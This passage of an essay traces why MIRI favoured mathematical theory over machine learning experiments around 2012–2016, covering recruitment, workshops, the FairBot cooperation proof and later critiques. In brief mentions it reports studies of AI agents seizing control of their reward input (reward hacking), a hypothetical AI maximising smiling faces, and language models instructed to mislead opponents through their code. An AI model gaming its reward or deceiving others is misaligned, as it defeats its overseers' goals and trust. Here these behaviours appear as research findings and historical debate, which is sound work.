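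One reader pointed out that original research would have been a better test, but teenagers rarely have any to show. Others added that research by high school students and undergraduates is often poor or owes a lot to the adviser who picked the problem. Contests were at least standardised and widely available, so they were a reasonable way to choose among people too young to have a research record, for someone who had already decided to recruit at that age.

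A reader warned that this decision would delay research, because students known only for olympiad or exam results would need another five to ten years of study before they could do basic research. A defender of the plan accepted the delay because the institute could use those years to interest the students in rationality and existential risk. On this timetable, students the institute found in 2012 would have started research between about 2017 and 2022, so they can't explain why the community worked on theory in 2012.

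One reader inferred that the institute planned to surround a single philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, with mathematicians, and asked who would catch his philosophical mistakes. The reader suggested a more even balance of philosophers and mathematicians, or a balance of skills in every recruit. Another complained that the institute's leaders came close to treating elite mathematical ability as philosophical ability. If the plan had succeeded, Yudkowsky would have had colleagues who could check his proofs but might have been less inclined to ask whether the problem needed proofs.

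### What would attract them

Before the institute changed its name in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser also posted an appeal on LessWrong inviting top mathematicians and "mathletes" to advise on strategy. His examples were people who had earned a top score at the IMO or been among the winners of the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. He wanted to know what would make the institute attractive to young people like them. Their two most common answers were earlier technical results and "one or two cool people already on the team". Most didn't care whether the institute published in peer-reviewed journals. Muehlhauser warned that people often misjudge their own motives, and planned to collect other kinds of evidence.

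The institute had few technical results at the time. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that its public research on Friendly AI up to the end of 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers. He also reported that top researchers most often complained that the institute's work wasn't formal enough, or that its descriptions were too unclear to be worth the effort to understand.

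Both answers pushed the institute towards mathematics. An organisation that wants to recruit mathematicians has a reason to publish theorems, whether or not theorems are the best way to make AI safe. Muehlhauser said something close to this in October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with three outsiders. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says technical work seemed to attract "higher-g thinkers" (people of higher general intelligence) more easily than strategy research did. This was among several reasons he gave for MIRI's move to technical research earlier that year, including the belief that nobody else would do the work and the fact that academics were more interested in it.

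Jacob Steinhardt, one of the outsiders and a doctoral student in machine learning, thought this was too simple. He said that different people have different relevant skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job. His disagreement with Muehlhauser matters for the whole supply explanation. If research talent is mostly general, gifted mathematicians could have learned to run experiments when experiments became worthwhile. But if it is mostly specific, MIRI was also choosing what its researchers would be good at for years to come when it selected for mathematics.

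### SPARC

The summer camp in Muehlhauser's plan, SPARC, taught rationality to high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It was free to attend, and he estimated the running cost at about $30,000. In 2012 it ran from 6 to 13 August. The organisers mailed invitations to many of the students they wanted and filled all the places they had for top talent. Christiano said SPARC relied heavily on contest results to choose students, partly because contests gave few false positives and partly because its instructors knew the contest community and had credibility in it.

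SPARC had no classes on existential risk. Muehlhauser expected it to draw talented young people towards altruism in general, and hoped to add a version for undergraduates if the institute could raise the money. One reader asked whether SPARC would do more good than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, which had excellent teachers, long experience and much better funding. The reader suggested that the institute could let those camps teach the students a lot of mathematics and approach some of them a few years later. The reply in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* was that the other camps taught different things and "don't put these young students into contact with us".

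Contact with students was useful to the institute even if they learned nothing about AI at the camp, because a gifted seventeen-year-old who had spent a week with people from this community would know whom to ask if the subject came up later. But that student would probably not have finished a first degree until about 2017, when experimental safety research was already well under way and machine learning was an obvious subject for a doctorate. SPARC may have increased the share of olympiad contestants in the field later, but it came too late to influence the choice of theory in the early 2010s.

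A later grant paid for copies of Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR for olympiad students, something like Muehlhauser's idea of 2012, but it too came after the field had changed. Of the efforts to recruit mathematicians, only the workshops reached adults who could start work at once.

### The workshops

In November 2012 the institute brought four researchers together for a week as an experiment. They produced the central result of a paper on how a formal language can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. This success persuaded MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013:

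| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probability and truth in formal languages |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Logical omniscience and agents that reason about themselves |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Same as July |
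| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Same as July |

In 2013, 35 different people filled the 55 places at the year's five workshops. Another seven people visited for the first day only. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, because most participants had not worked on them before. Only five of the twelve people at the April workshop stayed for all three weeks. FHI hosted the November workshop, the first outside Berkeley.

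MIRI held the April workshop to find out quickly which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute. Three lines of work made the most progress: Christiano's on probability and truth, Patrick LaVictoire's on when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and Benja Fallenstein's on how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. The September workshop built on LaVictoire's work, and the July, November and December workshops returned to agents that reason about themselves.

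This is good evidence that the participants affected the research, since twelve other people might have made progress on different problems. But every problem they were offered was already mathematical or philosophical. Their skills influenced which parts of the theory MIRI pursued, but the choice between theory and experiment had been made before they arrived.

The workshops also changed what MIRI published. Yudkowsky had been working on versions of several of these problems for years, mostly without publishing. In 2013 MIRI and its workshops produced five papers and seven technical reports on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser judged that this was about as much public progress as in all the earlier years since 2000, and possibly more. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 if unpublished work counted. The mathematicians contributed less to MIRI's theoretical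 outlook than to turning its existing theory into papers that other people could read and check.

### Who came

Fifteen of the 35 participants in 2013 had a PhD: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Most participants were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or people working independently, and only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Almost all were under 30, and three of the 35 were women.

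Mathematicians therefore held 60% of the workshop participants' doctorates, while 8.5% of respondents to LessWrong's 2013 survey gave mathematics as their profession. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different groups. The survey figure counts anyone who described their work as mathematics, including students, and very few respondents had a doctorate in any subject. The workshop figure leaves out the 20 participants without a PhD, whose fields MIRI didn't report.

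Comparing mathematicians with academic computer scientists in each group is fairer. In the survey, 8.5% were in mathematics and 9.4% in academic computing and AI. Among the workshop doctorates, nine were in mathematics and four in computer science, or five counting the joint degree. Relative to computer scientists, mathematicians were therefore about twice as common at the workshops as on the forum.

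Even this could be luck. If the thirteen people whose doctorates were purely in mathematics or computer science had been drawn at random from the forum's mathematicians and academic computer scientists, nine or more would have been mathematicians about one time in ten. The sample is too small to establish a preference for mathematicians on its own, though MIRI had openly declared one.

The figures also don't measure how much machine learning the participants knew. A computer scientist may have worked on learning systems or on the theory of computation, and a mathematician may have taken up programming. Nearly a third of the forum's readers worked in practical computing, which might also have been common among the 20 participants without doctorates.

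### From 227 applications to 23 participants

MIRI posted an application form for its workshops in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, excluding those it classed as junk. It had judged 60 applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop that year, and was still considering 47 applications.

MIRI had reached a decision on 180 applicants, with another 47 undecided, and found one in three of the 180 promising. Of the promising applicants, 23 (38%) came to a workshop in 2013, and others may have come later. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before, so eleven or twelve of the year's 35 participants, about a third, were relative strangers who came through the form. Twelve participants did not come through the form, which did not yet exist when the April workshop took place.

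Besides spam, MIRI threw out applications from people "clearly incapable of math research", such as someone who hoped to come to America to learn algebra. This probably excluded few serious candidates, but the first thing MIRI asked about an applicant was still whether they could do mathematics. An excellent experimenter with modest mathematics would have had little reason to apply for a week on logical omniscience, and might have looked unpromising at the next stage if they had.

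The workshops suggest that mathematicians predominated at MIRI both because they were keener than the forum's programmers and because MIRI preferred them. MIRI advertised mathematical problems, which would mainly attract people who enjoyed them, and then chose among those people for mathematical ability. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed without a breakdown of the 227 applicants by field.

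MIRI now had the young researchers Muehlhauser had wanted in 2012, but he found that their youth was a problem. The workshop participants were very bright, he wrote, but had few publications. He concluded that MIRI needed to attract more experienced researchers, who would probably know more of the related results and formal tools, have better research tactics, and be better at writing papers for peer review. The workshops had also led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped.

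People normally learn these skills from a supervisor. Recruiting young people let MIRI avoid the careers and commitments of older academics, but it also left MIRI with few people who could show the others how to do research. This shortage would have hampered experimental work even more than theoretical work.

### Courses and hires

In March 2013 MIRI published "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", a reading list for people who wanted to prepare for its work. Readers had asked for something like it the year before. One, a 20-year-old in the second year of a mathematics degree, wanted to know which textbooks to study and how to find out whether they could become a researcher. Another thought a syllabus might do as much good as SPARC for very little effort.

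By the end of the year about a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the page, and it had received more unique views than the donor page. Some supporters said they regularly sent it to clever young acquaintances. MIRI named one person, Nate Soares, who had used the textbooks to improve his mathematics enough to attend a workshop the same year.

The page is some evidence against the idea that recruits only did what they already knew how to do. At least one person learned new mathematics because MIRI's programme called for it, and other readers may have done the same. But MIRI chose what to put on the list, and it could have shown readers that it wanted experimenters too by publishing a reading list for them.

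MIRI expected to hire two participants in its 2013 workshops in the first half of 2014, though one hire depended on a visa. Muehlhauser said that people who could run an organisation were easier to find than people who could do research on Friendly AI. MIRI's staffing fit his account. At the end of 2013, four of its five full-time staff worked on management and operations, and Yudkowsky was the only full-time researcher.

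## What mathematical and philosophical training made possible

By the end of 2013, MIRI was choosing its researchers mainly for their mathematical ability, and many of the people it drew on had learned philosophy from puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. This training could have influenced the choice of research problems by shaping what people were able to do, what they saw as progress, and whose work they could judge.

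The most obvious way mathematical training could have led researchers to theory is by preparing them to do it. Someone who knows logic can start on a question about proofs immediately, but may need a year or two of preparation before doing useful experiments on neural networks. Choosing the question about proofs can be sensible, and this reason for choosing it weakens as people learn new skills.

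People with different training also recognise different things as progress. Mathematicians try to define a vague worry, and they count a good definition as progress even if there is no experiment to run yet. Machine learning researchers usually want a measurement first, such as the share of photographs in a standard set that a program labels correctly, so that they can compare methods and notice small improvements. In 2012 nobody had a way to measure whether a machine far more capable than people would be safe. An experimenter might have concluded that the problem wasn't ready to work on, while a mathematician might have thought the first step was to define it.

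The ability to judge other people's work matters most when hiring. A mathematician can check a stranger's proof line by line, even if the stranger has no degree. It is harder to tell whether someone has run an experiment well, and specialists often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if they had chosen at random. MIRI had few people who could tell a good experimental proposal from a bad one, so supporting work it could check was safer. But a correct proof can still be irrelevant, and mathematicians have no special skill at noticing that.

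Only the first of these routes would disappear once a mathematician learned machine learning. A retrained mathematician might still prefer definitions to measurements.

### Progress as MIRI saw it

In late 2013, Luke Muehlhauser described MIRI's idea of progress in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. He wrote that researchers had moved the study of causes from philosophy to mathematics and then to engineering, and that research on Friendly AI would follow the same path.

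For centuries, philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it was impossible, or possible only by experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough. They used probabilistic graphical models, diagrams in which arrows between variables stand for direct influence. Engineers then used this mathematics to write software that can infer causes from observations in seconds.

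For example, suppose that rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated overall, but on mornings when the grass is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have run if the night was dry. If wet grass caused either one, the two would be related overall. So unless the pattern is a coincidence, we can infer without an experiment that wet grass causes neither the rain nor the sprinkler to run.

According to Muehlhauser, Friendly AI began with vague wishes, such as that a machine should leave room for moral progress, and researchers had since turned small parts of these into mathematics. If he was right that the work progresses in this order, most of MIRI's problems needed mathematicians next, and its hiring followed from its strategy.

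Theory doesn't always come before engineering, however. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them, and machine learning researchers have often found that a method works before anyone knows why. Muehlhauser's example is useful for thinking about a problem that people could state clearly before they had anything to build, but less useful for thinking about a technology that might arrive before its theory.

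Muehlhauser also warned that people are much worse at fully translating philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, the mathematical version of the exhaustive hypothesis-testing that AIXI uses. He thought that, for subtle reasons, it did not fully solve the problem of learning from experience, although some sophisticated thinkers had claimed it did. He wrote that such mistakes could be fatal when someone built the first self-improving AI.

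### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Muehlhauser thought that MIRI's workshop participants had mostly succeeded in turning one philosophical idea into mathematics. This was "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for the view that people who reason alike should cooperate even when each could gain by letting the other down. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used these payoffs, with Player 1's first in each pair:

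| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Player 2 does, Player 1 gets one point more by defecting. The same is true for Player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

The argument for cooperating assumes that both players are completely rational and know this about each other. They face the same situation, so they will reach the same decision. They will get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they don't, so a rational player will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this reasoning to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It adds that Hofstadter thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar abilities, which is controversial among decision theorists. A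 critic can object, as in Newcomb's problem, that one player's choice has no effect on the other's.

In its philosophical form, the argument depends on what it means for two people to reason alike. To make this precise, game theorists in the 1980s imagined each player submitting a computer program that could read the other program's source code before choosing. Two of them, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz later named this kind of stable pair a "program equilibrium".

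But the exact-copy rule is fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't affect how it runs, will make the two defect against each other. Each program could instead simulate the other to see what it will do, but then the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

The paper by Barasz and colleagues centres on a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proof has to be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

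The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Most people therefore expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

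They were wrong because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and says:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". We expect this to hold for any good system, but Löb's theorem limits when the system can prove it. Suppose P is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If arithmetic could prove □P → P for this P, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can already prove, and can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

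The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which logicians know how to construct so that it is equivalent to □L → P ("if L has a proof, then P"). Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove □L → P, because that is equivalent to L, and it can prove □L by checking the proof of L. Together these give P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. The theorem assumes that the system also proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove □L as well, and P follows.

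Now take two FairBots, which may have different code. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and". Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | Each program's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that the other will. |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | This follows from step 1. |
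| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of two statements together gives a proof of each. |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | This combines steps 2 and 3. |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem applies to step 4, with "A ∧ B" in place of P. |

Step 5 is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it was searching for, and both players get 2 points. Neither program had to go first, because the proof covers both.

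The argument that two FairBots cooperate can't also show that they defect, because a FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it can't. A program with the opposite rule, which defected only if it could prove that its opponent would defect, would defect against its own copy for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate.

Unlike the exact-copy rule, this argument still works if the programs are written in different programming languages, and often if they rely on different axioms. The players only need to use a similar rule and be able to prove enough about each other, whereas superrationality was vague about how they had to be alike.

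No computer could run the original FairBot, because that would require determining whether a proof exists among infinitely many possible ones. Critch dealt with this by limiting the search to proofs below a certain length, counted in characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for these limited searches and showed that two of the limited FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

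FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 points when defecting would earn 3. To fix this weakness, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. For readers who found this unkind, they offered a facetious example. A person with a cold can treat the virus as a player that "cooperated" by not making them sicker, but nobody thinks they should repay it by infecting their friends.

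### What the FairBot result needed, and what it left open

This research needed logic, particularly provability logic, but no dataset or trained model. The only software was a program, written by two of the six researchers, that checked the results. The researchers did the work at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, although Vladimir Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate. A mathematician who had never worked on AI could contribute within weeks, which is how the ability route would work.

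People outside MIRI could also judge this work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version of the FairBot paper from a 2014 workshop at the AI conference AAAI, and Critch's theorem as published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

However, mathematical training can't explain why they chose this subject. Barasz and colleagues say that philosophical ideas about Newcomb's problem inspired the work. Machine learning also has mathematical theorists, who prove results such as how many examples a program needs before its predictions become reliable. MIRI's workshop participants could have worked on questions like that without needing any more experiments than FairBot did. Their training helps explain why they proved theorems, but we need the ideas that first interested MIRI and LessWrong to explain why those theorems were about ideal reasoners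 that read each other's code, as the framing explanation suggests.

The FairBot researchers showed that programs able to read each other's source code could cooperate, but they did not claim that this was practical. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would now cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Real players rarely exchange their source code with perfect reliability, and even the finite versions of these programs might take far too long to run.

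Reasoning from an opponent's code is also harder when the opponent is a learned system. FairBot can do it because its opponent's code contains the rule the opponent follows. A neural network's code is short and shows little about how the network will behave, because the behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, consider it impractical to feed one network's numbers into another, and doubt that the second could interpret them. They describe program equilibrium as still largely theoretical more than twenty years after Tennenholtz named it.

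They get around the problem by having language models write strategies as ordinary code, read the opponent's code, and revise their own in response to scores and software tests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had already done something similar in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first tested whether language models could understand strategic code, using 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model predicted correctly in about 88% of cases, and in about 84% when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

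These experiments are a late example of Muehlhauser's engineering stage, but they replace FairBot's proofs with a language model's fallible reading of the code. A player can inspect the program that a model submits but not the process that produced it, and some models in the second study had instructions to mislead their opponents through their code. Nobody could have run either experiment in 2013, because no language model could write programs well enough. This supports the strategy explanation, but researchers could still have studied simpler learning systems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite one such study, in which learning agents that could see into each other failed to settle on cooperation.

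### Did their training bias them?

In 2014 a LessWrong reader from outside MIRI complained that it valued mathematics too highly and had little interest in people who were good at computer science, AI or philosophy. The reader offered the supply explanation, suggesting that this preference might be why MIRI spent so much time on AIXI, which no computer could run.

A defender with a background in philosophy answered that the people around MIRI had a good mix of backgrounds, that "mathematics" was just MIRI's name for being precise, and that stating a problem formally would make it easier to interest AI researchers. Other readers argued about AIXI itself. One repeated MIRI's argument for starting with the simpler problem, which in this case assumed infinite computing power. The critic replied that the best existing AI systems weren't cut-down versions of a system with infinite computing power,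 so there was no reason to expect a path from one to the other. The critic added that it would be embarrassing if someone built a dangerous AI and asked MIRI for help, only to learn that MIRI had nothing that worked on finite machines.

AIXI had some use, even though the critic was right about how AI systems would develop. The defender cited a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that some of the AIXI-like agents they studied would take control of the input that delivered their rewards and stop pursuing rewards by the intended means. This behavior is close to reward hacking, which experimenters later studied in real systems.

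In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Thomas Woodside made a broader criticism, warning against "overtheorizing". Their example was someone who wants to build a mail-delivery robot and starts by working on differential geometry. They thought computer vision had made this mistake. In the 1980s many very able people treated recognizing objects in images as applied mathematics, but the methods that eventually worked came from large amounts of data, computing power and trial and error. In their view, the problem determines which methods will work, regardless of what researchers prefer.

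Hendrycks and Woodside also suggested how training can mislead researchers. Those who are good at mathematics have an incentive to believe that theory is important and to look for answers where their mathematics can help. This combines the routes of ability and perceived progress. Hendrycks and Woodside had the same suspicion of others, including experimenters at successful laboratories, who have an incentive to believe that current methods will last. Their argument therefore gives no reason to trust experimenters more than mathematicians when either group judges the other's methods.

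Hendrycks and Woodside's evidence about skills is more relevant to MIRI. When neural networks came to dominate machine learning, most researchers switched to them, but Hendrycks and Woodside judged that few of the earlier leaders stayed at the top. Those leaders were skilled in mathematics and statistics, while the new work rewarded intuition and rapid experiments. If they are right, research talent is fairly specific to the kind of research, as Jacob Steinhardt had suspected. But this is an impression rather than a measurement, and it concerns established professors, whereas MIRI's recruits were younger and had less to unlearn.

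Hendrycks and Woodside also conceded that it was hard to imagine anyone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s developing a technique that was still useful in 2022, because neural networks had made so much earlier work obsolete. This helps the early theorists' case, since experiments from that time would probably have become obsolete too. Hendrycks and Woodside thought datasets and people could have lasted, though. If more researchers had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors to train students in 2022. On this view, MIRI lost less by neglecting experiments than by failing to build a group of people who knew how to run them.

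Morgan Rogers objected in the comments that theory's poor record in machine learning was irrelevant to safety. Woodside replied that if trial and error could never make AI safe, people should work on theory, but he didn't believe that premise.

Rogers didn't claim that either, but thought Hendrycks and Woodside had drawn the wrong lesson from history. Theory had guided machine learning for decades, and researchers abandoned it because other methods produced more capable systems. That is weak evidence about which methods produce safe ones, since safety may require giving up some capability. Rogers also said theory had been useful, since researchers had used it to predict some failures and attacks before anyone saw them in a real system. Because plenty of people were already doing engineering, a few more theorists might help more than a few more engineers.

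The two sides therefore disagreed about how far trial and error could go without more theory, and neither side's evidence settles the question. A method's success on standard tests can't show that it will catch a failure no test has yet revealed. Theory might catch such a failure, but that doesn't mean anyone has a theory that will.

### Daniel Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's research on what it then called "highly reliable agent design", which was most of agent foundations. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, and he eventually fell back on a simple one.

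In Dewey's version, advanced AI will probably have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be disastrous. The best protection is to understand the subject properly. Dewey compared the search for this understanding to the basic science of Faraday, Maxwell and Turing, who were dissatisfied with existing explanations and made discoveries that later became very useful.

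In his reply, Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, used the programming language C to illustrate the danger of small early mistakes. In the early 1970s, C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security flaws.

Dewey agreed with much of the case, but doubted that MIRI's research would meet the need. He knew of no example of a complete mathematical description of reasoning, such as AIXI, helping anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he considered a much weaker benefit. He also thought MIRI's concepts might not fit the first advanced systems, especially if those systems resembled the machine learning of 2017.

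Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers from this programme. These reviewers and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers were mostly unenthusiastic, though the work's defender in 2014 had hoped that formal work would win such researchers over. The reviewers' training might have biased them against it, but Dewey thought this couldn't be the whole explanation. They usually described the papers accurately, and some were impressed by one of the papers.

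Dewey's view of MIRI's work on decision theory shows how hard such judgements are. He thought the work was a very significant advance, mostly because a handful of philosophers he knew had examined it seriously. Few professional philosophers supported it, which he blamed on social barriers and poor communication. He didn't explain AI researchers' lack of interest in the same way, because no comparable group of specialists had vouched for the rest of the programme. Dewey openly acknowledged this difference, but his conclusion still depended heavily on which specialists he trusted.

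Dewey gave a mature version of this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, assuming there was little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to have AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. He expected parts of his assessment to turn out wrong, and he gave weight to the much greater optimism of MIRI's researchers, whom he respected. He still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its current size, partly because other researchers and funders were unlikely to take up the work if it stopped.

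## How much machine learning the community knew

In 2017, Daniel Dewey doubted that MIRI's concepts would fit systems like the machine learning of the time. Checking whether they do requires machine learning expertise, meaning a research degree, peer-reviewed papers or professional work, not just coursework.

By this test, MIRI had almost no machine learning expertise in 2013 and probably not much more in 2016. By 2019 it was hiring engineers and paying a few people to learn machine learning, but most of this expertise in AI safety was at the companies and universities that had started working on safety since 2015.

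### MIRI and its critics in 2013

Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher at the end of 2013. He is self-taught and had published on rationality, decision theory and Friendly AI, so MIRI almost certainly had no full-time researchers with machine learning expertise. A few visitors may have had some, since four of that year's workshop participants had doctorates in computer science. Nate Soares, one of the participants, had been a software engineer at Google, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, but most programmers at Google in those years did not train learning systems.

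MIRI did hear from people who knew the field better. The three outsiders at its strategy discussion in October 2013 included Jacob Steinhardt, the doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei later moved to Google Brain, where he and Chris Olah led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI (2014) summarized twelve disagreements from the meeting and included Steinhardt's account of his side and Yudkowsky's replies.

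Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI would need principled probabilistic reasoning and a utility function people could inspect. He didn't think anyone could derive a statistical guarantee from watching a system behave nicely.

MIRI's lack of training in machine learning did not make all of its predictions worse. Steinhardt was right about which methods would scale, but Yudkowsky did better on two other points. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that answers questions. Yudkowsky expected such a program to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later, which is a fair description of neural networks. Steinhardt and Amodei also found it implausible that an AI built to make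 people happy would instead maximize the number of smiling faces. That failure is closely related to reward hacking, a problem in the paper that Amodei later led.

### The January 2014 conversation

Luke Muehlhauser talked to Steinhardt again on 21 January 2014. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it is a guide to the two men's views rather than their exact words.

Muehlhauser wanted to know how to interest other researchers in MIRI's problems. Steinhardt couldn't tell him how to persuade AI researchers that decision theory mattered, because he doubted that it would. Muehlhauser suspected that program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a given specification, might be even more useful than decision theory, and Steinhardt agreed.

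Muehlhauser then sketched how a safe AI might work. It could use whatever methods worked for vision and movement, and make its decisions in a small core that engineers had proved correct. This core would be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, the central part of an operating system, which engineers had already verified in this way. In his sketch, machine learning handled perception and movement, and safety research concerned the core. This wouldn't work for a system in which one large neural network both perceives and decides, because there is no separate core to verify. Muehlhauser's picture of AI still gave safety researchers little reason to study neural networks, a year after they had transformed computer vision.

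Steinhardt's knowledge of machine learning showed when Muehlhauser proposed work on how machines learn concepts. Steinhardt replied that the field was already good at this and that most of its researchers were interested in it. He thought tools for interpreting what a system had learned would be more useful, and mentioned autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. He also recommended treating safety as a series of increasingly difficult problems, beginning with existing systems. Muehlhauser objected that people couldn't simply test a self-improving AI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

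Yet Steinhardt proposed hardly any experiments. When Muehlhauser asked him where he would direct talented researchers, Steinhardt first suggested turning intuitive requirements into formal specifications, then verifying software with methods that combined logic and probability. He also mentioned moral philosophy. If MIRI had taken this advice, it would have replaced decision theory with another kind of formal work, which other computer scientists could recognise and evaluate. So even with more expertise, MIRI might have remained mostly theoretical in 2014. But Steinhardt was only one student, and he was answering a question about how to make a powerful system's safety highly certain, which lends itself to formal answers.

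We can't tell from the conversation how much machine learning MIRI's staff had studied. Muehlhauser talked readily about verification, but nobody tested his knowledge of other topics. Steinhardt suggested one reason MIRI had so few people like him. He said Yudkowsky's writing had drawn many people to LessWrong, but it was exciting and promoted a particular view, and sceptical researchers didn't necessarily want either. He thought Muehlhauser's plainer style would probably work better with academics.

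### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In June 2015, soon after becoming MIRI's executive director, Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its research team had three people and that a fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due to join in August. He also listed the measures MIRI used to judge its success, such as papers, forum posts, conferences, collaborators and progress on its core problems. None of the measures he listed covered experiments or software.

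In May 2016 Taylor announced a programme on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". MIRI (2016) had been neutral about whether advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, but recent progress had suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be powerful and general. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, whom she described as half of MIRI's team, would spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year. LaVictoire and Critch had both worked on programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other, so MIRI was changing its subject but keeping largely the same researchers.

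The programme consisted of eight research problems. The first was to design a system that detects when more than one rule fits its training examples. Suppose someone trains a program to recognise tanks, using photographs of tanks on cloudy days and of empty fields on sunny days. The program could learn to detect either tanks or clouds, because both rules fit every example. The rules give different answers for a tank in sunshine, so the program should ask a person instead of guessing. Another problem was to design a system that produces ordinary new examples of a concept. A program trained on 100 burritos should make another normal one, not a minuscule one that only technically qualifies.

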